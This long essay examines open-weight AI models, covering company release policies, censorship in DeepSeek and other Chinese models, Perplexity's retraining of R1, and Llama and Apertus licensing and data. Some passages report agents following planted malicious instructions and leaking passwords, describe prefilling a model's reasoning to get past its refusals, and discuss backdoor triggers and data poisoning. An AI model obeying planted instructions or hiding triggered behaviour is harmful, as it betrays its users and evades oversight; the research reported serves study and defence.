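The need for money also pushed OpenAI away from openness. In its account of the break with Musk, OpenAI (2024) wrote that by early 2017 its leaders had realised they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. The non-profit had announced $1 billion in commitments, but raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. Musk was suing the company when it published this account, so it had an interest in showing that he had agreed to both the secrecy and the profits. The emails support its claim that he agreed to the secrecy.

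In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The next month, according to its own timeline, it announced a profit-making arm with a cap on investors' returns. It published GPT-2's full weights that November, but offered GPT-3, in 2020, only as a service. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose even the model's size, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason mattered more, because a company would keep its weights private whether it wanted to sell access or feared misuse.

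### What OpenAI gave away in 2025

OpenAI next published the weights of a language model on 5 August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights. The larger runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor and came close to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on the main reasoning tests. The smaller needs only 16 GB of memory. The release was more useful to households than a model the size of Kimi K3 would have been.

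That January, after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong model, Altman had conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, noted that the company was still keeping its most valuable intellectual property to itself. OpenAI recommended its paid service to developers who wanted images, built-in tools or easy integration, so a good but limited open model could advertise the better paid one.

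OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) promised AI that was "not concentrated in the hands of the few", a phrase Altman had used ten years earlier in a draft of the company's founding statement. Much of the post, though, is about American influence. In it, OpenAI describes AI models as a form of soft power and hopes open weights will persuade undecided countries to build on "US-led rails". Washington's Action Plan had called for that kind of model two weeks before.

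OpenAI's safety test limits which models it will release openly. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the larger model on biology and cybersecurity data and trained it not to refuse requests, as an attacker might. Even then, the model fell short of the level of ability the company classes as high risk, which helped persuade them to publish it. The precaution is sensible, but if OpenAI keeps to that threshold while its closed models pass it, the gap between the models it sells and those it gives away must grow.

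### Meta, from the Llama leak to Muse

Meta's reputation for openness began partly with a leak. In February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but hobbyists already had them and were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. The leak is good evidence for the permanence premise. Meta also saw how much free work outsiders would do on a model they could get. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use, under its own licence.

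Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter released with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He argued that if other companies adopted Llama, they would build tools for it and make it cheaper to run, much as sharing server designs had saved Meta billions. He added that Meta would lose little of its lead by giving away one model, because competition was so intense, and that Meta, unlike the closed developers, did not rely on selling access to models for its income.

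Zuckerberg also wrote that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. But his safety argument creates a problem for anyone who holds the matching claim. He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions will be able to keep bad actors in check because they have more compute. Critics of the asymmetry premise worry about that same advantage, which the police would also have over a protester with the same model.

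Zuckerberg's commercial reasons for openness did not commit Meta to staying open. He had said that spring that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible. In July 2025, after reorganising Meta's AI work around superintelligence, he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He told investors the same day that some models were getting too big for most outsiders to run, and wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors.

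When Meta launched its new Muse Spark model in 2026, it did not release the weights. The programmer Alderson, writing at the time in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, saw this as part of a wider retreat. Alibaba was releasing more of its models first, or only, as a paid service, and Moonshot and Mistral had added conditions for larger businesses. DeepSeek, however, had loosened its terms.

Then Meta changed course again. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in the September edition of its survey that "a major US lab returned to open weights" during the previous six weeks. He didn't name the lab, but he probably meant Meta. Mozilla's ranking of models on 1 September had a separate category for weights that developers had promised but not yet released. If he did mean Meta, Mozilla was counting an announcement as a return, because Meta didn't release its weights until October.

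On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the third version of Muse Spark. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) recommends running it on two Mac Studios with 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per weight, the machines would read 42 GB for each token, less than a third of what Kimi K3 needs. Their combined memory bandwidth of 2.4 terabytes a second would allow at most 57 tokens a second, more than twice the maximum for K3 on four older Macs. A home user who needed four machines in July could run a strong American model on two by the autumn.

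Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta released the weights on "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that others must pay or ask permission. Meta now also offers developers hosted access to its models, so it has begun to build the business that Zuckerberg said in his letter it did not have.

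### When giving a model away pays

By the time a company decides whether to publish a model, it has already paid for the training. A company that cares only about profit will therefore publish if:

*gain to its other products + harm to its rivals' sales > its own lost sales + help to its rivals*

Suppose a social network could earn $300 million a year by selling access to its model. If it publishes the weights instead, outside programmers will make the model cheaper to run, saving the network $500 million a year on its own services, so it publishes them. Two years later, it could earn $6 billion a year by selling access to its newest model, while outsiders' improvements would save it $1 billion, so it keeps that model closed. Its executives could make both decisions without changing their opinion of openness.

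What a company gains or loses by publishing its models depends on its business. Nvidia also publishes models, and has a more durable reason than Meta did, because people who download them need processors to run them. A cloud company gains if customers run an open model on its servers. A young laboratory gains researchers and attention, as Sutskever saw. Companies whose main product is the model gain least and lose most by publishing it, and they tend to have the most capable models.

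A company must consider the cost of training when it decides whether to build another model. In July, Mozilla estimated that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned only 4 percent of the revenue. That is excellent for users but leaves developers little money to pay for the next model. This makes the two conditions in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 easier to understand, along with Meta's decision to limit commercial use.

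Alderson compares open weights to generic drugs. Hosting companies sell access to open models, generally for less than a tenth of a frontier lab's price, so the labs can't raise prices very far before customers leave. They have to earn their money on whatever open models can't yet do. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) cites research which found that moving from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70 percent in 2025 and saved customers about $25 billion. Ramaswamy and Perault work for Andreessen's investment firm, which has invested in companies that build on open models.

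The price pressure supports the monopoly claim, and it lowers prices even for customers who never switch. But open models differ from generic drugs in how they are supplied. A drug patent has to describe the invention and eventually expires, so competitors can then make a generic without the inventor's consent. Nothing comparable forces a company to release a closed model after 20 years, or ever. If developers stopped publishing open models, the existing ones would still hold down the price of old abilities, but the labs could charge what they liked for new abilities.

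AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* is more optimistic. It notes that five other major labs were already established when Meta stopped publishing its best weights, so the supply of open models hardly faltered. A year earlier, Meta's departure might have reduced that supply severely. This is a good answer to the claim that open weights depend on Zuckerberg. Two strong open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, came out while Meta's Muse Spark was closed.

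But having several suppliers protects users only if the suppliers are unlikely to all stop publishing for the same reason. All commercial developers face the comparison above, and as models become more valuable, it gives most of them less reason to publish. Many of the leading suppliers also answer to the same government, China's. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China.

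### Training over the internet

If companies can't be relied on, perhaps users could train a model together, but their machines would have to exchange a lot of data. Training adjusts the weights in many thousands of small steps, and machines sharing the work normally have to combine their adjustments after each one. For a model with 10 billion weights at four bytes each, that means sending about 40 GB per step. This takes moments inside a data centre, but 53 minutes over an office connection of 100 megabits a second.

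Prime Intellect, the open-source start-up whose researcher Will Brown criticised Anthropic's hidden limits, cut this traffic 400-fold in 2024. Each site trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps before the sites averaged their changes, and they sent each number as one byte instead of four. On the same office connection, a site would need about 13 minutes to exchange its changes after every 100 steps. The copies diverge a little between exchanges, but the averaging brings them back together.

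The result was INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens in about six weeks. Some 30 contributors supplied the hardware, which peaked at 112 Nvidia H100 processors on three continents. These data-centre machines cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece, so the contributors were well-equipped donors rather than people with home computers. Training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Meta had used about 630 times as many operations, and over 16,000 H100s, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model a few months earlier.

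Nous Research, another American start-up, was more ambitious. In May 2025 it began training Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, over the internet, and planned to use 20 trillion tokens. The full run would take 4.8 × 10^24 operations, far more than INTELLECT-1 took but only an eighth of what Meta had used to train its open model Llama 3.1 the year before.

For INTELLECT-3, in November 2025, Prime Intellect started with an existing Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion weights, and trained it further on 512 processors in a single cluster. This gave the public a better model than pooled training from scratch would have, but the company's best work now depended on Zhipu's willingness to release the original model. Alderson points out that distillation has the same weakness, because it usually needs a strong base model to train.

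The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta founded in 2023, hopes to pool training on a larger scale in Project Tapestry. Institutions that own clusters would be much better partners than hobbyists. Pooling lets partners train a model together on processors in different places, but somebody still has to buy enough processors.

### A research commons

Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to fund his proposed research commons. It would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute, state-of-the-art models and technical staff, so they could work at the frontier without joining a closed lab. He cites the internet as a precedent. Telecom and computing companies had strong incentives to build closed networks, but Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could use, and others built whole industries on them. In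 mid-2026, researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to build such a commons.

The internet is an encouraging precedent, but a protocol, like the Linux kernel, is cheap to design and costs nothing to copy. A frontier model costs billions to train, by Konwinski's own estimate, and has to be replaced within months. The public research programme that NTIA discussed in 2024 would have received about $430 million a year. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which Ramaswamy and Perault cite as a model for public support, has spent €24.6 million on more than 60 open-source projects, an average of about €400,000 each. That can maintain an important piece of software for years, but it would not pay for much of a frontier training run.

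Konwinski replies that a commons need not match the largest labs, because scarcity can push researchers towards methods that richer labs overlook. This argument has some merit, since a Swiss public consortium has already trained a fully open model, Apertus, on public supercomputers. A commons a year or two behind the frontier would be enough for the capture claim, which only requires a useful model that nobody can withdraw. The other two claims would require it to stay closer than that every year, with funding that a legislature could cut.

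Public funding also gives the government some control over what the commons builds. Officials could require filters, keep certain data out of training, or refuse to fund a model whose abilities alarmed them. They could not take back models the commons had already published, so citizens would be in their weakest position just before each release.

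## DeepSeek R1 and open weights from an authoritarian state

Until somebody funds a research commons, people who want a strong open-weight model will often get it from a Chinese company. That company answers to a government that censors the press, blocks foreign websites and tells AI developers what their models may say. Someone who downloads a Chinese model to escape control by the US government or American tech companies may get one with the Chinese government's control built in, and DeepSeek's R1 is the best-studied case.

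### What DeepSeek released, and what happened to prices

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said it performed on par with OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI agreed in *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. The MIT licence lets anyone run, change and sell R1. DeepSeek also allowed customers to train other models on answers from its paid service, and it gave away six smaller models distilled from R1.

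DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, according to the blog Useful Machines. Nvidia then lost $589 billion in market value in a day, the largest such loss in US corporate history, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. That loss reflects investors' worry about chip sales rather than how much customers saved.

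R1's effect on competitors is harder to measure. Prices were already falling quickly before its release, so it is uncertain how much R1 lowered them. OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1 at $4.40 per million tokens, but it had announced that model in December. R1 probably had more influence on OpenAI's position on open weights, since Altman made his admission about the wrong side of history in the month R1 was released, and gpt-oss followed in August.

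Later comparisons by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, give a better idea of how DeepSeek competes on cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, found that an American model did similar work to DeepSeek's best for 35 percent less. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* identified the American model as GPT-5-mini, a closed model. By the following spring, the advantage had shifted back to DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found the company's new model cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

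The monopoly claim predicts this for mid-range models, where open and closed developers keep undercutting each other's prices. The most capable models faced much less competition. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the frontier, and its scale implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high as V4's. A customer who needed GPT-5.5 could not have negotiated a lower price by threatening to switch to V4.

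### Censorship in the weights and on the server

A filter on the provider's servers doesn't affect people who download the model and run it themselves. But a developer can train the model itself to refuse or to repeat an official line, and then every copy behaves that way. DeepSeek's own app censors in both ways, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) carried out the main study of R1's weights, *R1dacted*. They gathered questions on sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit and Twitter, had GPT-4o write more, and discarded any that three other models classified as harmful. They then kept the 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. R1 gave 97 percent of these a stock answer favourable to China, without its usual reasoning, and refused the rest. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it answered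 that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

R1 censored 100 percent of the English questions only because of how the researchers chose them. When they translated the same questions, R1 censored 99.6 percent in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi. They also wrote 30 new English questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every question on 66 of them. But R1 showed no sign of censorship when it summarised and translated nearly 2,000 articles that had been censored or deleted from the Chinese internet. A reporter could have used it to translate a banned article about Tiananmen Square, even though it would have censored a direct question about what happened there.

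Other Chinese models of the time censored much less than R1. DeepSeek's V3, on which R1 was based, censored 13 percent of the 10,030 questions. Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 questions, though it was much stricter on Alibaba's own website. The six small models distilled from R1 censored 0.3 percent or less.

That last result may be too reassuring, because a fixed list of questions can evidently miss many of the topics a model refuses to discuss. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) tested the 70-billion-weight distilled model by prompting it to list subjects it should avoid and then making several requests about each. The model refused requests about human rights, protests, Tibet and the Chinese political system, among others.

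Studies that query a model through its developer's own service measure the model and the service's filter together. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the questions when asked in Chinese, while GPT-4o refused none. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

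The US government's figures look much milder. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions and counted how often the answers repeated misleading Communist Party claims. TechRepublic reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 did so in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. Overall, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many such claims as the American models. The two sets of results can both be right, because V3.1 is a later model than R1 and CAISI did not select questions that DeepSeek was known to censor.

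CAISI's security findings may matter more to users. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on, and in simulations some sent out their users' passwords. If a stranger can redirect an assistant, its owner doesn't control it, wherever it runs. CAISI had a political brief. The Action Plan told it to look for Chinese influence, and Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But its measurements are specific enough for others to check.

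### The Chinese models of 2026

Newer models still censor, though how much depends heavily on the language and the host. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* tested a Moonshot model from November 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The same request could concern Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented towns. DeepSeek refused 90 percent of the requests set in China and 11 percent of those set abroad. Kimi K2.6 refused 85 percent and 11 percent. General caution can't explain such a gap, but the researchers could not tell how much of it came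 from the weights.

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) found that Moonshot's own service refused 20 questions about company reports that Kimi K2.6 answered in full through another host, which suggests that the service, not the model itself, blocked them. Eight of the questions concerned a Chinese liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another six concerned Nintendo and were apparently refused by mistake.

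Running Kimi K3 without Moonshot's filter would probably not be enough to remove its restrictions on criticism of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and with requests involving criticism of China that appears in mainstream Western reporting. K3 complied 64 percentage points less often with the requests involving criticism of China. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of those 200 China-related requests, which could account for at most 27.5 points, so more than half the drop probably comes from the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance rate fell further, from 96 percent to 18 percent.

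American closed models also show Beijing's influence. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, links this pattern to the state media in training data. The effect is subtler than a refusal, and customers of a closed model can't retrain the weights to remove it.

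### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove R1's censorship and published the result as R1 1776 in February 2025. According to eWeek, the company's experts first identified about 300 subjects that R1 was likely to censor. Perplexity then assembled 40,000 prompts on those subjects in several languages and fine-tuned R1 to answer them. The original R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The new version discussed the financial risks, including Chinese retaliation against American companies.

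Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, using human annotators and AI judges to look for evasive answers. According to Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, the retraining removed the censorship without harming the model's mathematics or reasoning.

Outsiders partly confirmed this. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776, and it censored none. For 600 of the questions, they then compared the accuracy of its answers with that of the original R1, which they had tricked into answering. Two AI judges rated the original more accurate, one in 58 percent of cases and the other in 62.5 percent. For instance, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen Square. The judges may have made mistakes, and they only compared the answers, so the result doesn't show how often either model was wrong. But it suggests that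 training a model to discuss a subject doesn't ensure that its answers are accurate.

Rager and colleagues found a more serious problem in the 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. It refused none of the politically sensitive topics at 16 bits per weight, but refused ten groups of them when they compressed it to 8 bits. The compressed version went back to a stock refusal when asked about Tiananmen Square. Perplexity's own paid service had been running the compressed version, and the company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Retraining had probably changed many weights only slightly, so compression, which rounds the weights, undid some of the changes.

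People who run models at home are the most exposed to this problem because they depend on compression. The 70-billion-weight model needs 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 70 GB at 8 bits, so someone with a 96 GB computer could have run only the version in which the censorship came back. Other compression methods might not have this effect, but a careful user would have to test each one.

### What skill and compute it takes

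Naseh and colleagues thought that retraining a model of R1's size was beyond academic budgets. Memory is the main obstacle. Conventional fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight, because the machine has to store each weight, the change it is about to make and some running totals:

*671 billion weights × 16 bytes = 10.7 terabytes*

Holding R1 in memory for retraining would fill about 135 processors with 80 GB each. The retraining itself takes relatively little computation because R1 uses only 37 billion weights for each token. If Perplexity's 40,000 examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.8 × 10^19 operations (6 × 37 billion × 80 million), which the 135 processors could finish in well under an hour. Renting the hardware for a week of trial and error might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Perplexity also needed people who understood Chinese censorship,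 engineers who could train a very large model, and annotators to check the results.

A university or a group of newspapers could probably do this, though a household could not. Only one organisation has to do the work, because everyone else can download the corrected model. R1 1776's Hugging Face page listed 57,030 downloads in one month, though those users had to trust Perplexity's judgement instead of DeepSeek's.

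Individuals can also try much cheaper methods. Naseh and colleagues got R1 to answer 98 percent of the censored questions by supplying the first few words of its reasoning, repeatedly if necessary. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested methods on two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, both small enough to run on a single processor, using 90 questions that often drew false answers. The three most effective methods were letting the model continue a piece of text without the usual chat format, showing it 16 truthful answers to other questions, and fine-tuning it on examples of honesty unrelated to China. The strongest methods also worked on an updated R1 and a much larger Qwen model from 2026, though none removed every falsehood.

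These results support the control premise fairly well, at least for censorship that users know about. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square is easy to notice, and many people looked for one. Naseh and colleagues also showed how easily a developer could hide less obvious censorship. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary training examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan, while its math and science scores barely changed. If a developer did the same for a mining dispute in a country that few testers think about, users might never learn that there was anything to correct.

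### Why Beijing allows it

Since R1 came out, observers have expected the Chinese government to stop these releases, but the releases have continued. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that official policy supports arguments both for and against expecting a crackdown. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness" and also for AI to be secure and controllable.

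Chinese laboratories may release open weights because they are still catching up. They can build on each other's published models, and a company that is behind has fewer sales to lose by giving its model away. If this is the main reason, releases should become rarer as Chinese models approach the frontier. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts were already warning of a change in the rules as GLM-5.2 closed the gap.

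Another explanation is a shortage of chips. American export controls limit how many processors Chinese companies can buy, so they struggle to serve customers worldwide. If they publish the weights, foreign hosting companies can run the models on their own processors. Moonshot paused new subscriptions when K3 came out, which fits this explanation. But the shortage explains the companies' behaviour better than the government's, and it would no longer be a reason to publish weights once China made enough chips of its own.

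The government may also want influence abroad. Catherine Thorbecke writes in the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that China spent nearly two years getting the world hooked on cheap, open models. Beijing's main aim is more plausibly commercial dependence than spreading its political views, since Kimi K2 Thinking censors least in the languages foreigners use. That dependence gives Beijing leverage only if foreigners believe it might withhold the next model.

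All three explanations are probably partly true, and none gives Beijing a reason to keep releases going indefinitely. In July 2026 officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed new export controls on AI. Thorbecke thought Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

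DeepSeek has since made it easier to keep a model closed. A policy it published on 3 December requires separate approvals for selling access to a model and for publishing its weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). The company will compare each candidate model with the strongest one people can already download and with the leading closed models, an approach similar to NTIA's marginal-risk test. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights.

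If Beijing stopped the releases, the capture claim would still hold for the copies people already had, but the other two claims would be weaker. A year without any new open model would lengthen open models' lag behind closed ones from Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months to 16.4 months. Closed models could then handle tasks about 7.9 times as long as open models can, up from 1.74 times. Meta's Muse Spark Open and other Western models would fill part of the gap if their developers kept publishing and the US government, which was debating its own restrictions in July, let them.

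### What people in China can use

No company could lawfully offer an uncensored model such as R1 1776 to the Chinese public. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. Rules issued that summer require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator checks how services answer political questions and can fine companies or shut them down.

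Someone in China with the weights and a good enough computer could privately use the same methods as Perplexity or Naseh and colleagues. How many people do so is unknown. Most people use the official services, where the restrictions cover more than criticism of the government. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were especially likely to refuse to help people organise, even for a peaceful pro-government campaign. Rewording a request sometimes gets past a refusal, but Pan and Xu found that Chinese services can also delete whole conversations and act against the user's account.

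## Llama, Apertus and how much openness independence requires

People who suspect that a model contains hidden censorship could search its training data, but developers of open-weight models seldom publish that data. Meta released its Llama models without their training data and under a licence with several restrictions. Swiss researchers trained Apertus on a public supercomputer and published nearly everything that went into the model. Comparing the two helps show how much a developer must publish before its users are independent of it.

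### What Llama's licence allows

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute Llama 4 for free, even in commercial products. They must display "Built with Llama", and if they use Llama to train another model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama". The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences did not let people train other models on Llama's output.

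A company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse for any reason. The licence counts users in the month before Llama 4 came out, so a start-up that grew past the threshold later would keep its rights to that version. The clause therefore affects few companies other than Meta's largest rivals.

Everyone who uses Llama must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Nobody may use it to operate critical infrastructure, for instance. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a company that runs Burlington's electricity grid. Stallman's freedom to run a program for any purpose rules out conditions like this.

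Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also withholds the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. Meta blamed uncertainty about the EU's AI Act, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*. People in the EU may still use finished products that contain the model. An employee of an American company who lives in Paris may use the model for work, but not for a personal project. A newsroom in Basel could build on Llama 4, while one a few kilometres away in France or Germany could not.

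Two other clauses matter more for independence. If someone breaks the terms, Meta can end their licence, and they must delete the model. The licence also ends automatically for anyone who sues claiming that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property. For example, if a regional newspaper used Llama to search its archive and then found that Meta had trained Llama on its articles, it would lose the right to run that search tool as soon as it sued. Apertus uses the Apache licence, which has a much narrower clause that withdraws only patent rights, and only from people who sue over patents.

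Meta would struggle to enforce these clauses against a private person, because it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. The file keeps working regardless of the licence, so Llama's users can keep running it, but they have no permanent legal right to do so. A dissident may not care about that, but a newspaper, a union or a hospital that obeys the law could still have to stop using the model.

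### Two models that came with their data

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. According to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) in *Apertus*, the release includes the weights, the training code, the tests, checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), and scripts that reassemble the training data from openly available sources.

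The training data contained 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it was not in English. The team left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the owners objected. Training the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The team estimated that it could repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 processors. That is more than a third of the processors in Alps, one of the ten most powerful supercomputers in the world.

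The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, went slightly further with its Olmo models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the actual tokens they trained on, the code and every checkpoint. Their main model has 32 billion weights. Training its first version took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

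In Ai2's own tests, an updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scored close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. It got 78 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, against Qwen's 71, and 58 percent on graduate-level science questions, against Qwen's 67. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, Olmo 3.1 Think takes up 16 GB, so it would fit on a laptop with 24 GB of memory.

Apertus did much worse on the same tests, scoring 0.1 percent on the mathematics and 28 percent on the science. Much of the difference in mathematics is probably because Olmo 3.1 Think reasons at length before it answers. Ai2's previous 32-billion-weight model, which didn't, scored only 0.9 percent on the mathematics. Choosing the data as carefully as the Swiss team did may have weakened Apertus, though publishing the data does not in itself make a model weak. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a model on Apertus, told Swissinfo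 that being truly open-source means giving up some data, which affects performance. An engineer whose company uses Apertus estimated in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was already about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

Some users find Apertus good enough. The canton of Ticino is introducing an in-house system based on it to translate confidential documents, and the canton's migration office benefits most. According to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, the Basel news site Bajour runs the model locally. Its journalists built a tool that searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. A small newsroom using its own copy of a model to check up on its government is close to what advocates of open weights have in mind.

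Ticino and Bajour could have kept their documents just as private with Llama, but Apertus also let them find out what had gone into the model. Bajour's editor, Samuel Hufschmid, said that with Apertus "we know what we're building on".

Few people have chosen Apertus so far. By September 2026 it had about four million downloads and at least 70 known deployments. According to UC Today, Llama had 476 million downloads when Qwen overtook it in February with 942 million.

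### What each component lets a citizen do

Llama 4 supplies weights, a restricted licence and some of the code. Apertus and Olmo supply everything in this table except the compute.

| Component | Run the model | Adapt it | Share it | Inspect it for hidden behaviour | Rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Essential | Essential | Essential | Allow private testing without limit | Useful for comparison |
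| **Licence** | Makes it legal | Makes it legal | Decides who may host it for others | Can restrict sharing of a corrected copy | Can forbid training on the model's output |
| **Code** | A short program is enough | Saves work | Little effect | Shows how the developer trained and filtered | Essential |
| **Data** | Not needed | Lets people mix old examples with new ones | Not needed | Shows what the developer taught the model | Essential, or a close substitute |
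| **Compute** | Essential, owned or rented | More than running takes | Not needed | A little for tests, a lot for retraining | Millions of dollars even for Olmo |

A citizen can run, adapt and share a model without its training data. The data matters when the citizen doesn't trust the developer, or when the developer stops making new models and somebody else has to take over.

### Why weights don't show what a model learned

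Anyone with Llama's weights can test the model as often as they like, but the weights contain no record of the training. Each training example changed billions of numbers very slightly, and nobody can recover those individual changes from the final values.

Researchers have trained models that behave normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then behave quite differently. Ordinary safety tests often miss such behaviour, and further training doesn't always remove it. If the phrase has four words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about six billion billion possibilities (50,000^4). A tester who tried a million a second would need about 200,000 years to try them all. Researchers can narrow the search by studying the numbers inside the model, but they cannot yet certify that a model has no hidden trigger.

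A tester who has a model's training data can search it for planted text instead of guessing what might be there. The Apertus team added synthetic text to the training data so that researchers could study poisoning, in which someone plants examples to change a model's behaviour. It published this text as a separate dataset that anyone can read. If Meta had planted similar text in Llama's training data, outsiders would have to discover the effect by testing the model.

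When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders also can't easily check whether a model was trained on the questions later used to test it. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which rewarding a model at random during training improved its test scores as much as rewarding it for right answers. This can happen if the model had already been trained on the test questions, because almost any further training then brings the answers back.

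Access to the training data doesn't let people check everything about a model. A person reading five tokens a second would need about 95,000 years to read Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens. A computer can search them quickly, but someone still has to decide what to search for. Recent experiments have found that a model can pick up unwanted traits from data that looks harmless. The published data also might not be exactly what the developer used.

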